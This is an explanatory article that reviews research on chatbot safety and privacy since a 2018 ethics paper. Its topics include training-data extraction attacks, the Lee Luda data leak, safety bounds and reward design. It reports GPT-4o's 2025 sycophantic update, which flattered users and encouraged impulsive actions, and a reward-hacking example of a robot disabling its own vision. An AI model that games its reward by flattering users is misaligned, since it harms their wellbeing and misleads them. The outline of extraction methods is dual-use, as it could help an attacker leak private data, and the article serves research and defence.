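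With ordinary training, the secret had an estimated exposure of 31. Differentially private training with ε at 0.65 reduced exposure to 1.1, about the level expected for a number that was never planted, but raised the model's error on unseen text from 1.17 to 1.69. Adding a tiny amount of noise, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee, still reduced exposure to 2.8 and raised the error only to 1.26. Private training took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Henderson and colleagues had recommended investigating differential privacy and automatic anonymization for chatbots, but tried neither.

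### Extraction from large models

These experiments left open whether an attacker could recover training text from a large model without knowing what to look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that this was possible with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples and picked out 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with the probability another model assigned. OpenAI helped them check these against the training data, and 604 contained passages copied from it word for word. One included a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. Some of the passages each appeared in only one training document.

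Carlini and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues among those who had studied attackers with prior knowledge of the secret. The attacker in the 2017 experiment actually knew the key, not the secret, but the contrast with the attack on GPT-2 is fair because that attack needed neither. Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models memorize more. In one comparison, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had memorized 18 times as much as the smallest, with 124 million.

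As models improved, it became harder to tell memorization from good prediction, because a capable model can often complete a sentence correctly without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured the difference with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly for ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and an estimated 1.84% of comparable passages written after its training ended. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore prediction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are much better evidence of memorization.

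Cooper and colleagues propose two conditions for calling text extractable. The model must give it a higher probability than comparable text it has never seen, and it must be nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts. The second condition makes a large difference. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to get only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

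The planted-secret experiment does well by these standards, at least for the random identifiers. They are impossible to predict, so the experiment needs no comparison with unseen text, and an attacker who has the key needs only one attempt. It is still doubtful whether a real attacker would have the key.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) found that long passages of copyrighted books could still be recovered from some of them in 2025.

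### Lee Luda

A South Korean company, Scatter Lab, did much of what Henderson and colleagues had warned about. Its chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, played a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month. In January 2021 users complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Users of Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, also protested that their private conversations appeared to have leaked, as Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*

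South Korea's data protection authority fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, that April after an investigation. The authority found, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, that Scatter Lab had used some 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, collected through Science of Love and a second app, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It had told users only that their data might serve "new service development". It had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations.

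The chatbot Lee Luda answered by choosing from a database of 100 million real messages that Scatter Lab had collected from women in their twenties, so it could leak a message without memorizing it. Henderson and colleagues used the same basic design, with public Reddit comments, for their typo test, but they tested privacy only on a model that generates text. Differential privacy in training would not have protected the women, because the chatbot repeated stored text. Scatter Lab would have had to remove the personal details or leave the messages out.

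About 300 people initially joined a class action against Scatter Lab, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)* reports that the court found no clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymized the data and that the training counted as scientific research, and awarded up to 400,000 won per person. Scatter Lab appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

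## How the paper defined safe behaviour and what it asked of developers

"Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems" defines a chatbot's behaviour as safe if it has no offensive or harmful effect on the people in the conversation, and it treats privacy as a separate topic. The chatbot Lee Luda hurt both the users it insulted and the women whose private messages it used as replies, but this definition covers only the users. A chatbot that agrees with a user's racist joke might count as safe if the user is the only other person in the conversation and enjoys it.

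Henderson et al. suggest that developers could apply the definition by preventing a chatbot from producing offensive or discriminatory content. But a reply that contains nothing offensive can still be harmful. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie et al., 2021) reprints an exchange from a study of voice assistants in which a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who ran the study rated the potential harm as death.

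### Accidents, objectives and danger areas

The definition builds on the idea of accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), but changes "unintended and harmful behavior" to "unintended or harmful". The new wording would also include harmless glitches and harm that the designer intended. Henderson and colleagues don't comment on the change, so it may be a slip.

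Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by cause. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Harm can also arise during learning, for example when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits their paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, usually had limited potential to cause harm. Henderson and colleagues applied the framework to these supposedly less dangerous systems.

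Henderson et al. asked developers for performance guarantees, a proper objective and interpretability. Guarantees matter because training can become unstable and leave a model that behaves unpredictably. An objective is the quantity a model is trained to maximize or minimize. For a chatbot that books tables, the objective could be to finish the task in as few turns as possible, but nobody had a good equivalent for open-ended chat. Even the simple objective can go wrong, because a medical chatbot that learned to use few turns might not ask about allergies. Interpretability means being able to find out why a chatbot produced a particular reply, so that a person can intervene and prevent it from happening again.

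The paper describes three areas where these needs are most urgent:

- **Health.** Researchers had already tried chatbots for managing diabetes. Henderson and colleagues wanted accurate advice and also a good bedside manner.
- **Emotional wellbeing.** They mention Woebot, a chatbot for people with symptoms of depression and anxiety, and suggest that it may be safer not to raise topics that could make a depressed user worse.
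- **Context.** A car's assistant should not tell a driver to take a "sharp left" at high speed or startle them with a loud sound.

Henderson et al. wrote that in all of these settings, a chatbot must recognize when a user is vulnerable, monitor their condition and act accordingly. They called this a requirement for live use but did not explain how to build such a system. The system would also have to collect the kind of sensitive information that their privacy experiment had shown a model could leak.

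### A conditional guarantee

Henderson and colleagues thought an absolute guarantee of safety was probably impossible, because it would require a complete definition of safety in dialogue. Their most specific proposal was a conditional guarantee, in which a developer would train a safety classifier and then put an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot writes a reply the classifier flags. The paper gives no formula or example, but a simple version needs only basic statistics.

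Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer takes 10,000 messages at random from those that users send. The chatbot answers each one once, and the classifier flags none of the replies. If the true rate of flagged replies is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier would flag at most 0.03% of replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious, two-sided bound, which would give about 0.037%.

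The limit of 300 in a million applies to flagged replies, and a classifier misses some unsafe ones. If it catches 80% of them, the limit on unsafe replies rises to 300 / 0.8 = 375 in a million. A chatbot that writes a million replies a day could therefore still write hundreds of unsafe ones daily. To lower the limit on flagged replies to one in a million, the developer would need about three million replies with no flags.

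The calculation also fails if users send different messages from those in the sample. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested a version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. When it continued ordinary conversations, a classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies. When it continued conversations in which crowd workers had tried to provoke chatbots, human judges rejected 45%. The change from a classifier to human judges can hardly explain the whole gap.

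Xu and colleagues cited the proposal for an upper bound but used their classifier as a filter. If it flagged the user's message or the chatbot's planned reply, the program changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. This raised the share of acceptable replies in the hostile conversations from 55% to 87.2%. Training the classifier on other hostile conversations raised the share to 94.4%. People found the filtered chatbots about as engaging as the original.

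Xu and colleagues had people judge the filtered chatbots because a system tested with its own filter will "appear to be perfect". The same problem could make Henderson and colleagues' guarantee worthless. If a chatbot discards every reply that the classifier flags, the probability of a flagged reply is zero, however many unsafe replies the classifier misses. The developer needs a different classifier or human judges to calculate a meaningful limit on the probability of an unsafe reply. But human judgement is expensive, so samples are small. Xu and colleagues' test had 180 conversations, and even the best result rules out only failure rates above roughly 9% for such conversations, at 95% confidence.

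### Estimating rare failures

Modern chatbots produce harmful replies so rarely that a small test may find none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The bias tests in Henderson et al. (2018) had a similar gap between beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply, and sampling.

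To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activations. They sampled replies from this version and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies reply x as harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the risk of another.

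In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a small test was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten riskiest to predict the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, and this assumption is also the main weakness of the simple bound.

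Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit on the risk for a given prompt. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at each word, and search it for harmful replies. The total probability of the harmful replies they find is the lower limit. This can prove that a model has at least a certain level of risk, but not that it is safe. *C-SafeGen* (2026) is closer to the 2018 proposal, because it calculates an upper limit on a model's risk that holds with a chosen probability.

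### Rewards and live users

A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning has to explore by sometimes trying replies whose effects are unknown. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the danger with a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Henderson and colleagues warned that exploration with live users could be fatal in settings such as medicine or driving. They recommended restricting what the system may try or including a measure of risk in its training.

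Henderson and colleagues warned that a badly chosen reward could be "catastrophic", especially if the chatbot learns from users in real time. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded through user ratings can raise its reward by flattering people. They asked for rewards that discourage and limit unsafe behaviour, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to write such a reward because nobody had worked out how to evaluate dialogue.

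Ryan Lowe, one of the paper's seven authors, later co-led InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models with human feedback. People rank replies, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model explores before release, using the reward model instead of live users, so the main danger lies in the choice of reward. Lowe's part in both projects does not prove that the 2018 paper influenced InstructGPT, which built on other research into learning from human preferences.

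OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because of a problem with rewards. The new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's concerns included mental health and emotional over-reliance.

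OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage that also mentions changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

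This fits the warning about rewards well. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply, which is a poor guide to whether it was good for them. But OpenAI's own account is tentative, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The warning about exploration fits less well, because OpenAI trained the model on collected feedback before releasing it. The company did test the update on live users in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because of good results with users.

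A conditional guarantee based on a classifier for offensive language would not have helped, since flattery isn't offensive. OpenAI would have needed a classifier for sycophancy, so it would have had to anticipate the problem. Its tests before release did not catch this, and it had not explicitly told its testers to look for sycophancy.

### Later definitions and users in distress

Later researchers paid more attention to how a reply's meaning depends on the conversation. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites Henderson and colleagues as one basis for its definition of a safe chatbot. It defines a safe chatbot as one that responds fairly and amicably, recognizes risks to health and emotional wellbeing, and avoids giving opinions on sensitive topics. Sun, Xu and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of messages and replies in which every reply is harmless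 on its own, and existing safety tools did badly on these pairs.

Two of their categories closely match danger areas in the 2018 paper. "Unauthorized expertise" covers medical advice from a chatbot that isn't qualified to give it. "Risk ignorance" covers replies that overlook a danger to the user, as when someone asks whether suicide is the only way out and the chatbot calls it a good option. Their taxonomy also includes harm to people outside the conversation, which Henderson and colleagues' definition left out, so a chatbot that agrees with a hateful statement is classed as unsafe even if the user is pleased.

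Dinan and colleagues divided unsafe behaviour into three effects. A chatbot may produce harmful content itself (the "instigator" or Tay effect), go along with a user's harmful content (the "yea-sayer" or Eliza effect, after a 1960s chatbot that reflected users' statements back to them), or give unsafe advice in a dangerous situation (the "impostor" effect). Their paper does not cite *Ethical Challenges*, although Dinan knew of it, having co-written papers that do.

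Later researchers called the notion of safety "ill-defined" because it varies between cultures and people and changes over time. For example, "go out and meet your friends" is normally good advice, but following it would have broken the law in many countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. They therefore offered tests that can find particular faults but cannot prove that there are none. Henderson and colleagues would probably have agreed that the definition varies, since they wrote that it may depend on the setting.

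The two papers differ more on what to do about a user in distress. Henderson and colleagues suggested avoiding subjects that might make a depressed person worse. Taken literally, this advice could lead a chatbot to ignore signs of suicidal thoughts. Dinan and colleagues wanted chatbots to detect such signs and respond with text prepared by experts, such as an emergency number. In 2021 they knew of no open-source tool that could detect these situations in conversations with chatbots.

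OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Such conversations are hard to detect reliably, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the users' distress. But with this many people, even a very low rate of bad replies in these conversations could affect many of them.

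### Releasing code and models

Henderson and colleagues considered reproducibility part of research ethics. They called it "paramount" to release code, trained models and the details of training. Automatic scores are a poor measure of conversation, so other researchers may need to talk to a chatbot to find out how good it is. Without the model, they can rely only on the examples its developers chose to print. Henderson and colleagues put supplementary material for their own experiments online. Their main table gives counts next to most percentages, so a reader can spot the probable error in VHRED's offensive-language rate.

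Henderson and colleagues did not discuss the risks of releasing a model. Their privacy experiment suggests that anyone who has a model trained on private conversations can search it for secrets indefinitely. Xu and colleagues point out that users of an open-source chatbot can also remove a separate safety filter. This was one reason they also tried to build safety into the chatbot itself, by replacing unsafe replies in its training data with changes of subject.

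By 2021 the conflict between openness and safety had become a practical problem. Google had declined to offer a public demonstration of its chatbot Meena, citing safety. It had not released the model either, which made its experiments hard to reproduce. To avoid blocking useful research, Dinan and colleagues proposed compromises in which developers could give a model only to researchers who apply, release smaller versions first, or offer a demonstration to a limited number of adults. They also asked developers to consider who would use a model and what harm it might do before deciding on its release.

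The leading commercial developers are still much less open than Henderson and colleagues wanted, which limits who can check their models' safety. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internal activations, so they used models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Olmo families. Outsiders can't do the same with the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer them only as a service. Jones and colleagues tested Claude, including versions without the usual safety training, but eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic. Developers of downloadable models also differ in how much they disclose. Olmo comes with its training data, but Meta didn't release Llama's.
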